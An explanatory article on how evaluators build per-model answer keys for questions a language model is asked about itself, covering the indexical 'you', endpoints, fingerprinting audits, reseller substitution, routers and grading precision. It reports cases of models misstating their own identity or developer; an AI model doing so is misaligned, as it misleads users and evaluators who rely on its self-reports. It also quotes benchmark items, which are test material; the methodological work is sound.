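# Answer Keys for Questions a Language Model Is Asked About Itself, and Whether Scores Can Be Compared Across Models

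## Questions whose correct answer depends on the model being asked

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text of its own. Researchers test these models mostly with questions about the world, in subjects such as chemistry, law or mathematics. They also ask a model self-knowledge questions, which are questions about the model itself, such as what it is called, who made it, how much text it can take in and what it can do. To mark the replies, the tester needs an answer key, which records what counts as a correct answer to each question.

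For a chemistry question one key serves every model. "Which company developed you?" behaves differently. Among the models in *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how language models come up with ideas, are GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which come from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Suppose that a tester asks these three who developed them, that each answers truthfully, and that the tester marks all the answers with one key:

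| Model asked | Truthful answer | Marked with the key "OpenAI" | Marked with the key "Anthropic" | Marked with the key "DeepSeek" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | right | wrong | wrong |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | wrong | right | wrong |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | wrong | wrong | right |

Two truthful answers fail if the key names one of the three companies, and all three fail if it names a fourth. A single key can also reward a false answer. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes an exchange in which Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer. That answer would have earned a mark if the key were "OpenAI".

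### A key that takes two arguments

The key to a chemistry test is a function of the question alone, k(q). The key to a test of self-knowledge is a function of the question and the model, k(q, m), and its value is the set of answers that are correct when m is the model asked. (It is a set because more than one wording may deserve the mark; how testers compile it is a separate matter.) A per-model key is what remains when m is held fixed: the column of correct answers for one particular model. If a(q, m) is the answer that model m gives to question q, then its score on a test of n questions is

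score(m) = (1/n) · Σ 1[a(q, m) ∈ k(q, m)]

where the sum runs over the questions and the bracketed term counts 1 for an answer that the key contains and 0 otherwise.

One can calculate how many truthful models a key fails if it leaves out m. If every model in a group tells the truth, a single key passes only those models for which it is true, so the best single key is the most common answer in the group. *Re-Search* has six such models from five developers. Two come from OpenAI, so the key "OpenAI" passes two truthful models out of six, and any other key passes one or none. The models' training text ends at six different dates, between June 2024 and August 2025, so a single key for that date can pass at most one of them.

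Some self-knowledge questions have the same correct answer for every model tested. For these constant-key questions, k(q, m) = k(q, m′) for any two models m and m′ in the test. "Are you a human?" is one example. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 14,381 test items, asks "Do you need to eat three meals a day to live?" and offers the options No and Yes. A tester can safely treat No as the correct answer for every language model. *AwarenessBench* labels the group of 1,456 questions that includes this one "model-specific", which fits the subject of the questions but doesn't indicate whether their correct answers vary between models.

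Whether a question has a constant answer key depends on which models are tested as much as on its wording. "Which company developed you?" has a constant key if the test includes only Claude models. "Can you take images as input?" has a constant key across Anthropic's current models, which all accept text and images according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. Adding a text-only model to the test would make that key vary.

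A correct answer to a constant-key question is also weaker evidence that a model has information about itself in particular. A model that denies needing three meals a day may be repeating what is true of all language models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) distinguishes answers specific to the model from answers that are correct about AI assistants in general. When models were shown the exact evaluation questions and asked to predict their own behaviour, their predictions correlated with that behaviour at 0.24. When they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, their predictions did just as well, at 0.28. The distinction between specific and general answers also applies to questions about a model's name and developer, but the figures do not, because they come from questions about conduct, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back.

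A few questions about a model have no answer key. *AwarenessBench* includes "What is your favorite ice cream flavor?", and no fact about a model makes "vanilla" correct. *AwarenessBench* asks the question in ten separate sessions and scores how far the replies agree. The score is the sum of the squared shares of each distinct reply, so ten identical replies score 1 and ten different replies score 0.1. This measures consistency and can't be checked against k(q, m), which has no value for this question.

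### What the word "you" contributes

The key varies because of the word "you", which is an indexical, an expression whose reference can shift from one occasion of use to the next, as with "I", "here" and "today". In *Demonstratives* (1989), the philosopher David Kaplan distinguished two sorts of meaning in an indexical, its character and its content. Linguistic convention fixes the character, which stays the same on every occasion. The content is what the word picks out on a particular occasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, Kaplan represented a character as a function that takes a context and returns a content, and in a second work of the same year he gave each context an addressee and made that addressee the content of "you".

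"Which company developed you?" therefore has a single character, but a tester who sends it to GPT-5.4 is asking about GPT-5.4, and one who sends it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asking a different question, about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The key k(q, m) works like Kaplan's function with one step added. The wording and the addressee together determine the question, and the facts about the addressee then determine the answer.

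The word "you" has one meaning but can refer to a virtually unlimited number of things, so it is not ambiguous and the usual remedies for ambiguity fail. Convention gives an ambiguous word such as "bank" a small, fixed number of meanings, so a tester can reword the question or accept a right answer under each meaning. If a tester treated "you" the same way and accepted "OpenAI", "Anthropic" or "DeepSeek" from any model, the three truthful models in the table would pass, but so would a DeepSeek model that claimed to come from OpenAI.

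Replacing the pronoun with a name does not help either. "Which company developed Claude Sonnet 4.5?" has the same correct answer for every model, but it is a question about the world, and any model trained on the relevant text can answer it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could answer it correctly and still name another company when asked "Which company developed you?". The encyclopedia gives a similar example with a person. John sees his reflection in a pizza parlour mirror and takes it for another customer. He thinks this customer looks too thin and wants him to eat a large slice, but does not want a slice himself.

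In English, "you" can also mean people in general, as in "you need to eat to live". In *AwarenessBench*, Li and colleagues rule out this reading by stating before the questions that "you" means the model itself. People could still dispute what "you" refers to when a company sells one set of weights under several product names.

### What a tester is connected to

To look up an answer in k(q, m), the tester has to know which model m is. Several layers lie between a typed question and the thing that answers it, and people don't distinguish them in everyday talk.

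The lowest layer is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds to its input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on whether developers should release weights to the public, describes them as capturing "what the model has learned". The architecture specifies the calculation that uses the weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and proposed that "model" should cover only the trained parameters and architecture. It defines a "system" as the model together with other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

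A model version is one fixed set of trained weights that a developer releases under a name, but a name does not always identify a single version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 refers to one snapshot of a model, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot. Anthropic dropped the dates from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards, so the short identifier now refers to one fixed snapshot. A tester who records only the short identifier has therefore specified a fixed version for a 4.6 model, but not for a model from the generation before. Anthropic also warns that even when the weights are fixed, changes to the systems around a model, such as safety classifiers and the logic that selects each next word, occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

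An endpoint is the address at which a provider serves a model to callers. One model version can have several endpoints. Claude Opus 5, for example, is available from Anthropic directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A new address does not necessarily mean a new model. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, part of the manual for the company's coding tool, describes a setting that changes where the tool sends its requests but not which model answers them.

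The model usually receives text that the user never sees along with the question. The system prompt, which the developer, provider or caller places before the user's message, may contain the model's name or today's date. The chat template, the fixed format that turns a conversation into model input, labels each message as coming from the system prompt, the user or the model (the "assistant"). Some templates also insert additional text.

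The correct answer to the self-knowledge question "Who wrote this message?" changes with the conversation, even when the model stays the same. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical text in each of the chat template's three roles and asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B who had written it. The probability of the answer "you" was 0.77 when the template marked the text as the assistant's and at most 0.07 otherwise.

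### Kinds of fact, and where the answers come from

Self-knowledge questions ask for several kinds of fact, and a tester has to look for each in a different place.

The best record of a model's name and version is the identifier in the tester's own request, checked against the provider's documentation. Some answers also need a date. Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Opus 5* lists that model, released on July 24, 2026, as "latest", but the company has since released Claude Opus 5.5. The correct answer to "Are you the newest Opus model?" therefore changed from yes to no, even though the model's weights did not change.

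The developer's name appears in the release announcement or the model card, a document that developers publish alongside a model. The model's own answer can't replace these sources, because models sometimes misidentify themselves. Li, Zhuang and colleagues examined 27 models in 2024 and found that about a quarter misdescribed their identity. They also collected earlier user reports in which Google's Gemini-Pro claimed in Chinese to be a Baidu model and GPT-4 gave its name as GPT-3.

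Architecture and size (the number of weights) are easy to establish for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and inspect. For other models, the tester has to rely on what the developer publishes or on outside estimates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) bases its estimates on accuracy on rare facts, which rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. Because stored facts take up room in the weights, the most obscure facts a model gets right set a lower bound on its size. An answer key built from a model's own descriptions of its architecture would only check the model's claims against its own claims. Repeated questions do produce detailed and stable descriptions, but according to *Another Blueprint In The Wall* (2026), their provenance is weaker than their presentation suggests.

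The context limit is the amount of text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Providers publish the limit, and a tester can also retrieve it with a program. Anthropic's overview lists one million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and 200,000 for Claude Opus 4.1. The limit may depend on the request as well as the model version. According to a 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a million tokens only if the caller turned on a test feature.

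The training cutoff is the date at which a model's training text ends. An answer key can need many different entries for one developer's models. Anthropic gives August 2023 for Claude Opus 3, July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8. Some other developers give no date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found reported cutoffs for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B but no public statement for DeepSeek-V3.2, and *Re-Search* had to rely on an outside estimate for one of its six models.

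Some of a model's capabilities are documented, such as what it accepts and which tools it can use. Anthropic's listing service reports whether a given model accepts a web search tool, but an administrator at the customer's organisation can still turn the tool off, so the correct answer to "Can you search the web?" can differ between the model version and the customer's account. No document records skills such as whether a particular model can solve a particular physics problem. One task in *AwarenessBench* gave each model 453 expert-level questions, asked it in a separate conversation whether it could answer each of them, and counted a "yes" as correct only if the model had in fact got that question right. The answer key for that task is the model's own performance, so the tester has to run the model to obtain it.

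## Which model the word "you" refers to

The function k(q, m) takes a model as its second argument, but a tester sends questions to an address and reads the replies. The word "you" could refer to any of several things behind that address, and the correct answer to "What model are you?" can differ between them.

Suppose a bank takes Gemma 4, a model whose weights Google publishes, trains it a little further and names the result BankChat 2. A hosting company runs BankChat 2 at an address that it still lists as BankChat 1. The bank's website sends simple messages to that address and difficult ones to a larger model from another company, and presents both models to customers as an assistant named Penny. A customer types "What model are you?"

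| What "you" refers to | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| The weights | Gemma 4, with further training by the bank |
| The named version | BankChat 2 |
| The endpoint, as listed | BankChat 1 |
| The product | One of two models, depending on the message |
| The character | Penny |

The bank is invented, but each of these gaps between a name and what lies behind it has a documented counterpart.

### Weights from one company, a name from another

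Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, released Palmyra x6 in August 2026. As Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026), in *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*, explain, Writer did not build the model from nothing. It started from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the developer Z.ai, left the architecture unchanged and adjusted the weights in a single pass over a small collection of machine-written examples of tool use. The training minimised

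L = −mean(P · log p) + 0.1 · KL(base ‖ new)

In the first term, p is the probability the new model gives to each token in the examples, so the term falls as the model learns to reproduce them. (P is the same probability used as a fixed weight, which concentrates learning on tokens that already have a high probability.) The second term is a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of GLM-5.2. Writer also tried a weaker penalty but chose the stronger one, with a low learning rate, to keep the new model close to its base.

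"Which company developed you?" therefore has two defensible answers. Writer chose the examples, ran the last stage of training, named the result and sells licences for it. Z.ai trained the base model, which Du and colleagues write largely governs what the model does outside tool use. Because "developed" could describe either company's part in the work, the usual remedies for an ambiguous word help. A tester can ask separately which company released the model under its present name and which trained its base model, or can accept both names as answers to the original question. Questions about architecture don't have this ambiguity, because the correct answer is the same for Palmyra x6 and GLM-5.2.

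The answer to a question about conduct can also depend on the system message that Writer's endpoint automatically adds to each request. Du and colleagues measured the message's effect with 500 expert-written prompts designed to elicit dangerous help. On a scale where 100 is safest, Palmyra x6 scored 67.0 with the message and 55.4 without it, while GLM-5.2, the model it was built on, scored 58.4. So the answer to "Are you safer than the model you were built on?" is yes if "you" refers to the endpoint and no if it refers to the weights.

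### When the label on an endpoint is wrong

A caller cannot inspect the weights behind an endpoint, so they normally have to trust the label. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) describes an easy way to check it, using requests such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Language models agree on many of these, but each has some unusual answers that it gives repeatedly. For example, one model may keep answering "petrichor" when most answer "lavender".

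Parikh put 96 such requests to 94 models, eight times each, and counted how often each model gave each answer. These counts are the model's profile. To identify an unknown model, Parikh collects some of its answers and gives every candidate the score

Σ log [ (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 · V) ]

The sum runs over the unknown model's answers. For each answer, n is the number of times the candidate gave that answer to that question, N is the number of times the candidate answered the question, and V is one more than the number of different answers across all the models. The method picks the candidate with the highest total. Adding 0.1 prevents a single answer that the candidate never gave from ruling it out.

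Suppose that V is 20 and the unknown model answers "petrichor". A candidate that gave this answer in six of its eight replies contributes log(6.1/10), and one that never gave it contributes log(0.1/10). That word makes the first candidate 61 times as likely as the second. Most answers distinguish the candidates far less sharply, so the method needs a few dozen. With five answers, it picked the right model out of 94 only 28.1% of the time, but with forty it did so 92.5% of the time, against 1.1% for a random guess. In a blinded test at a second hosting company, with nearly all 96 questions, Parikh identified ten models out of ten. The method can only choose among models that have a profile, so it assigns any other model to its nearest relative.

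On October 2, 2026, Parikh applied the method to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosting companies. The audit covered 96 endpoints offering 13 open-weight models, and Parikh fixed the provider for each request so that OpenRouter could not redirect it. All the calls together cost $7.20. Of the 96 endpoints, 92 matched their label. The other four came out as follows:

| Label | Closest profile | Rank of the labelled model among 94 | Parikh's conclusion |
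|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91st | Gemma 4 under another name |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2nd | Probably Kimi K2.5 with reasoning off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5th | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4th | Unresolved |

The Llama 4 Maverick endpoint is the clearest case. When Parikh asked it three times for its name and maker, two of the replies named Gemma 4 and Google DeepMind. Two other endpoints labeled Maverick answered Llama and Meta every time. The suspect endpoint also billed exactly as many input tokens as Gemma 4 does for the same messages. The provider said it serves Meta's official release of Llama 4 Maverick, but did not address the token counts. By October 20 the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter.

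A tester who took the answer key from the label would have marked "Gemma 4" wrong, although it was probably true, and would have given a Gemma model credit for calling itself Llama. The model's own claim can't be used to correct the key, but the one-word answers and the bills are both independent evidence that the model was Gemma 4.

Letting OpenRouter choose the provider can also mix answers from different models. On the day of the audit, four out of ten such requests for Llama 4 Maverick came back with the suspect endpoint's token counts. If the models behind all the Maverick endpoints had correctly named their makers, those ten requests would have produced six answers of "Meta" and four of "Google". The tester would have concluded that Llama 4 Maverick is inconsistent about who made it, although the answers came from two models and were all correct.

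The Kimi K2.5 endpoint probably had the right label. The other endpoints offering Kimi K2.5 wrote out reasoning before answering on every call, but this one never did. When Parikh switched reasoning off at the others, the three that returned usable answers were also identified as Kimi K2, an earlier model. That setting alone could therefore explain the mismatch, in which case "Kimi K2.5" is still the correct answer. But the one-word answers can't rule out that the provider was serving Kimi K2.

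An unresolved label matters more for some questions than for others. Mistral runs the Mistral Small 3.2 endpoint, and the closest profile belonged to a later Mistral release. "Mistral AI" would be the correct developer whichever of the two was running, but a question about the version has no reliable answer key. For the DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint, even the developer is uncertain. The closest profile belonged to Alibaba's Qwen on the first run and to xAI's Grok on two later ones, so Parikh accepts neither as the model served.

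Palmyra X5, the predecessor of Writer's x6, may also have a second developer. Writer has not named its base model. Among the other 93 models, its profile is closest to that of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, whose own closest match is Palmyra X5. This makes a shared origin plausible, but Parikh points out that two models can answer alike without one being derived from the other. A careful key would list Writer as the developer and leave the base model blank.

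### How different a model can be and keep its name

Parikh's method finds the known model that an endpoint most resembles. A stricter test is whether the endpoint's output is statistically indistinguishable from that of the weights it claims to serve. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected completions of the same prompts from an endpoint and from the published weights. They measured how similar two completions are by counting the positions at which both have the same character, and then calculated

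MMD = S(reference, reference) + S(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 · S(reference, endpoint)

where S is the average similarity between completions drawn from the two sources named. If both sources produce text in the same way, completions resemble each other as much across the sources as within them, and the result is close to zero. The endpoint fails if the result is larger than chance would explain.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran this test on 31 endpoints where nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. An endpoint can fail even if the provider hasn't swapped in another model. The provider may have stored the weights at lower precision to save memory (quantization), added a statistical watermark to the text, or made a mistake in the settings that select each word. Most people would still call a model "Llama 3 8B" after any of these changes, and an answer key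 should treat it as the same model.

The size of the difference doesn't settle whether an endpoint runs the original weights either. On one task, the output of Perplexity's endpoint for Llama 3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights as much as the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from a different company, did. Yet Gao and colleagues did not conclude that Perplexity was running something else. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of how hosting companies serve open-weight models, also compares services that share a model's name without claiming that every endpoint runs identical weights.

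Outright substitution seems to be more common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", which resell access to commercial models without documenting where they get it. The researchers found 17 such services in use in 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in all, with a fingerprinting program that compares answers to a set of queries with those of known models. Eleven endpoints, or 45.8%, matched a model other than the one advertised. Parikh's figure was four out of 96, but the two groups of endpoints are hardly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues excluded services such as OpenRouter that disclose where they send requests.

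In seven of the 11 failures, the matched model came from the same developer as the advertised one, as when an endpoint sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the other four, the developer was different too. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched a small model from the GLM family, one sold as GPT-4o mini matched a Qwen model, and one sold as DeepSeek-Chat matched one of Google's Gemma models. If the matches are right, an answer key copied from the labels would be wrong about the model at 11 of the 24 endpoints and wrong about the developer at four.

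The matches are probably right in most cases. When Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints of their own and substituted the model at three of them, the program was correct 96% of the time. They still treat a match as evidence of a substitution, not proof. A tester is unlikely to notice a substitution from ordinary test scores. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model that seems to have replaced GPT-4o mini scored 42.9%, while the real GPT-4o mini scored 44.6%.

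Audits can also lead to false accusations against providers. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took five small open-weight models and changed only the system message, not the weights. The three messages ranged from a single space to about fifty tokens of customer-service instructions, so each audit method was tested on 15 cases in which the provider was honest about the weights. Gao and colleagues' test flagged a difference in ten of the 15 (67%), and for three of the five models every message triggered it, even the single space. A second method, which checks how probable the responses are under the reference model, flagged a difference in eight (53%).

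Wang and colleagues' own method, AgentProv, did so in one of the fifteen cases (7%). It ignores the wording of replies and offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, to see which it picks. Over many such choices, a model shows stable preferences that a short system message rarely changes. The method also told apart the models in all 630 pairs drawn from 36 models, so its tolerance of added text was not due to a failure to detect differences. Wang and colleagues tested only fifteen cases and designed the winning method themselves, so the exact percentages are less trustworthy than the general finding that added text can mislead audits based on wording.

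That finding makes the 11 failures among the Llama endpoints less certain, because a hidden system message may have caused some of them. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in live services when they tried the three methods on nine OpenRouter endpoints. AgentProv accepted seven and Gao and colleagues' test accepted one, but nobody outside the hosting companies knows which verdicts were correct.

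The ten rejections in the controlled experiment were mistakes if the auditor wanted to identify the weights, which had not changed, but they were correct if the auditor wanted to identify the endpoint, because the added system message changed what callers received. Benchmark designers face the same choice. If "you" refers to the weights, an added system message interferes with the test and should be removed, but if it refers to the endpoint, the message is part of what the tester is asking about.

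### Products that switch models between messages

Some products use more than one model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that inside ChatGPT the name covered a group of models, including gpt-5-main, gpt-5-thinking and a smaller "mini" version of each. A program called a router chose between them. "GPT-5" was therefore a correct answer to "What model are you?" if "you" meant the product. If it meant the weights, the correct answer was the name of one model in the group, and it could change from one message to the next.

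The following month OpenAI began testing a second kind of switch. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said it might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional. The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder noted that users had no other obvious way to tell.

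Asking the model doesn't fully solve the problem, because the question is a new message and may go to a different model. Suppose a user who normally talks to GPT-4o writes about something distressing, gets a reply from GPT-5 and then asks "What model are you?" The router may send this harmless question back to GPT-4o. The answer "GPT-4o" would then be correct for the new reply but not for the one that prompted the question. Testers can avoid this by sending their questions to a named version through the developer's API, but their scores then measure that version and are weak evidence about the product.

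### Whether a character can keep its name on new weights

So far, a model that gives the name of another company's model has counted as wrong unless it runs on that model's weights. Arguably this is too strict, because "you" could refer to the character the model presents. If the invented bank replaced both models behind Penny but kept Penny's name, manner and rules, customers could reasonably say they were still talking to Penny. Similarly, another company's model might be trained on a large amount of text written by Claude and present itself as Claude, with Claude's manner and professed values. Perhaps the Claude character has then moved to new weights, as Penny would have. In that case "I am Claude" would be a fair description of the character, and a tester who marks it wrong has assumed that "you" refers to the weights.

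The philosopher David Chalmers gives some support to part of this argument in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He holds that we talk to virtual entities, each bound to the memory of one conversation and distinct from an abstract model or the hardware that runs it. He calls them quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On this view, one interlocutor could conceivably survive a change of model halfway through a conversation. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that this account focuses on the mechanics of conversation and leaves out phenomenology, the question of what experience, if any, such an entity has. An answer key needs only the mechanics, though the omission may be a serious gap in a theory of artificial minds.

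Even if Chalmers is right, a false statement about the underlying model is still false. An entity that exists in a conversation runs on some model, and "What model are you?" is most naturally a question about which one. The entity can be wrong about that, just as people can be wrong about their own blood group.

The argument from characters is strongest for "What is your name?", because names are set by convention and the bank's customers call the assistant Penny. It is much weaker for "Which company trained you?" or "When does your training text end?", since only the weights have a training history. The argument also requires a consistent character. The case for accepting "Claude" as the correct name is stronger for a model that calls itself Claude and behaves accordingly in every conversation than for one that switches between Claude and ChatGPT from one reply to the next.

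A model that has been given a character can usually still be identified from its answers. Parikh told 14 models "You are Ava, a friendly assistant" and then asked each one 31 of the one-word questions four times. Matching the answers against the 94 profiles identified the right model 91% of the time, compared with 100% without that instruction. "Ava" can therefore be the right answer to a question about the character, while a tester can still check which model is playing it.

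A tester can choose one referent for "you" and state it without deciding what people are really talking to. The prompt could say, "In these questions, 'you' means the released model version that is producing this reply, whatever name or role it has been given." *AwarenessBench* already does something similar when it tells models that "you" does not mean people in general. Under this rule, the tester can mark "I am Claude" wrong for any model that Anthropic did not release, without taking a position on whether characters survive a change of weights. The definition has to appear in the prompt, because if it appears only in the benchmark's documentation, a model that takes "you" to mean its character may have correctly answered a question that the tester did not intend.

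The named version is the most practical referent for "you", because developers publish most of the relevant facts version by version. The tester must then make sure that this version is the one replying. For an open-weight model, the surest way is to download the weights and run them. For other models, the developer's own endpoint is the best source, but it is fallible, since one of the two endpoints that Parikh could not resolve was Mistral's own.

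## How an answer key is written for each model

Once a tester has decided that "you" means the named version producing the reply, they must write down which replies count as correct. They choose the facts to ask about, find sources for them, and date the entries. They also decide how precise a reply has to be, which wordings count as the same answer, and who or what will compare the replies with the key.

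Researchers have written answer keys in different ways. For their 2024 study of 27 models, Li and colleagues gathered official documents and technical reports, checked by hand that these came from the developers, and used a language model to extract the facts. They then compared each model's replies with what its developer had claimed.

Two later studies wrote the facts as short sentences in the first person. Both were looking for traces of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another and the new model may pick up the first one's name. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, wrote one statement per model. The statement for Phi-4 gives its name, its developer (a team at Microsoft Research) and its country (the United States). They print statements for seven models but none for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they also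 tested. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tested 16 models and gave their grader three to six sentences about each. The three about Qwen3.5-Plus give its full name, its developer (Alibaba Group's Tongyi Lab) and the company's country (China).

Lee and colleagues' loose score flags any reply that contradicts the model's statement. Their strict score doesn't use the statement and flags a reply only if the model claims to come from OpenAI or Anthropic, or to belong to the ChatGPT or Claude series. The strict score therefore applies one key to every model, even though a claim that is false for one model can be true for another. Lee and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on a literal reading of the grader's instructions, its truthful answer, "I am Claude, made by Anthropic", counts as false. They report almost no suspicious replies from Claude, so they presumably made an exception.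 The strict score also misses any false identity that isn't on its list, so a DeepSeek model could claim to be Gemini and pass.

### Choosing the facts and the sources

The facts in the key have to cover the questions in the test. Lee and colleagues list 25 questions, which they also translated into other languages. The statements cover some of these well, such as "Which team or company developed you?" Other questions are about facts that the statement for Phi-4 doesn't include, such as whether the developers work with universities and whether the technology relies on open-source projects. Because the loose score flags only contradictions, Phi-4 would have passed even if it had invented a university partner, as long as it named Microsoft correctly.

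Krishna and Jain's answer key is more detailed for some models than for others. Their test asks which model is replying, which company developed it and which country the company is from. The key has one sentence for each question for DeepSeek-V3.2, but six sentences for GLM-4.5, including the company's full legal name and its origins at Tsinghua University. The additional facts matter only if a model volunteers something about them, but then a GLM model has more ways to contradict its key than a DeepSeek model. The key also places DeepSeek in China but Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, in Beijing, so a reply of "Shanghai" would fit DeepSeek's entry and contradict Moonshot AI's. A tester who wants to compare models should include the same facts in the same detail for all of them.

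Besides the model's own documentation, a key may need sources for facts about the company, such as its address. Legal filings are better than a website for this, because they are dated and a listed company is accountable for errors in them. News reports are most useful for dating a change, such as a merger. Krishna and Jain's list gives no source for any of its entries, so a reader who doubts one has to search for a source.

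Tables compiled by other researchers are a poor substitute for these documents. Li and colleagues' table of their 27 models lists the company behind Hailuo AI as "Hailuo", but MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Hailuo AI among MiniMax's own products. The table also lists the company behind Yi as "Yi", though another table in the same study correctly has 01.AI. For three fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2, it lists the company as Hugging Face, which is a site where people publish models. A tester who graded replies with this table would mark Hailuo AI wrong for saying that MiniMax made it, though Li and colleagues may not have graded any replies with it themselves.

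### How precise a reply has to be

Suppose a tester asks a model listed as Qwen3.5-Plus what it is, and it replies, "I am Qwen, made by Alibaba." The reply is true, but whether it is marked correct depends on how much detail the key requires. A family key requires only the name that a developer's related models share, a version key requires the exact release, and a developer key requires the company. The table compares this reply with four others the model might have given.

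| Reply from Qwen3.5-Plus | Family key: Qwen | Version key: Qwen3.5-Plus | Developer key: Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am Qwen, made by Alibaba" | right | incomplete | right |
| "I am Qwen3.5-Plus" | right | right | not given |
| "I am Qwen3.6-Plus, made by Alibaba" | right | wrong | right |
| "I am a language model from Alibaba" | not given | not given | right |
| "I am Claude, made by Anthropic" | wrong | wrong | wrong |

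The difficult entry is "incomplete". If the grader can only choose between right and wrong, the tester has to decide in advance how a true but imprecise reply will be marked. "Qwen" would pass under Lee and colleagues' loose score because it does not contradict "Qwen3.5-Plus". Krishna and Jain's grader has to decide whether the reply "matches the known facts", and their key contains only the full version name. The grader would probably accept "Qwen", because its instructions mention the model family as one kind of identity statement, but they include no rule for replies that give only the family.

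Under a literal reading of Krishna and Jain's rules, "I am Qwen3.6-Plus" is a direct false claim, just as "I am Claude" would be, although the first reply is off by one release and the second names another company's model. A tester looking for signs of distillation would want to distinguish the two replies, but both would mislead someone who relies on the model to report its version in a log.

The level of the key should match the question. "What is your name?" calls for a family key, since marking "Qwen" wrong would be unfair. "Which exact version are you?" calls for a version key, because "Qwen" does not answer it. For a vaguer question, such as "What model are you?", it is safer to grade each reply at all three levels and report three scores. A reply that gives the right version also gives the right family, so the version score cannot exceed the family score. The gap between them is the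 share of replies that named the right family but gave no version or the wrong one.

### Different names for the same thing

Even at a fixed level of detail, a correct answer can usually be worded in more than one way. Krishna and Jain credit Qwen3.5-Plus to Alibaba Group's Tongyi Lab, whereas Lee and colleagues credited an earlier model, Qwen-Max, to Alibaba Cloud. A tester who asks a Qwen model "Which company developed you?" should accept either of these or plain "Alibaba". Lee and colleagues' key lists the company behind GLM as Zhipu AI. Krishna and Jain's later key lists it as "Z.ai (Zhipu AI)", which is better because it contains both names.

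Spelling causes trouble if a program looks for an exact match. Krishna and Jain's list has "Kimi-K2.5" with a hyphen and "Kimi K2.6" with a space. Elsewhere in their paper, they call GPT-5.4 Nano "ChatGPT-5.4-nano", which isn't in their key for that model. A program can ignore hyphens, spaces and capitalization when comparing names, but "GPT" and "ChatGPT" still won't match. The tester has to list that variant or leave the decision to a grader that can interpret the answer.

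Some names are closely related to a model but are not names for it. The entry for Seed-2.0-Lite, a ByteDance model, mentions that ByteDance also develops an assistant called Doubao. If the model replies "I am Doubao", a grader might take that sentence as a reason to accept the answer or as evidence that Doubao is something else. The tester could have prevented this by writing down whether "Doubao" is an accepted answer. Similarly, the entry for Gemma 4 lists Google DeepMind's location as "the United Kingdom and the United States", so a grader has to guess whether naming only one of them is correct.

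No tester will think of every correct variant of an answer beforehand, so it is reasonable to add another after reading the replies, provided the tester then regrades every reply. Otherwise, grading will be most lenient for the models whose replies the tester read most closely.

### Entries that are wrong and entries that become wrong

Krishna and Jain's key wrongly puts MiniMax's headquarters in Beijing. MiniMax's annual report from April 2026, four months before the study appeared, gives the headquarters address as a building on Guiqing Road in Shanghai. The mistake could have come from the name of a subsidiary in the company's listing document, Beijing Jizhi, but MiniMax also has a subsidiary called Shanghai Jizhi, whose business includes developing foundation models. The error appears twice because the entries for MiniMax-M2.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 are identical except for the model's name.

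Listing Beijing instead of Shanghai in MiniMax's key probably had little effect, because the test asks for the company's country and both cities are in China. However, one prompt asks where the model's creator can be found, and a MiniMax model that correctly answered "Shanghai" would have contradicted its key. Even then, the grader may have ignored the city, because its instructions focus on the names of models and organisations.

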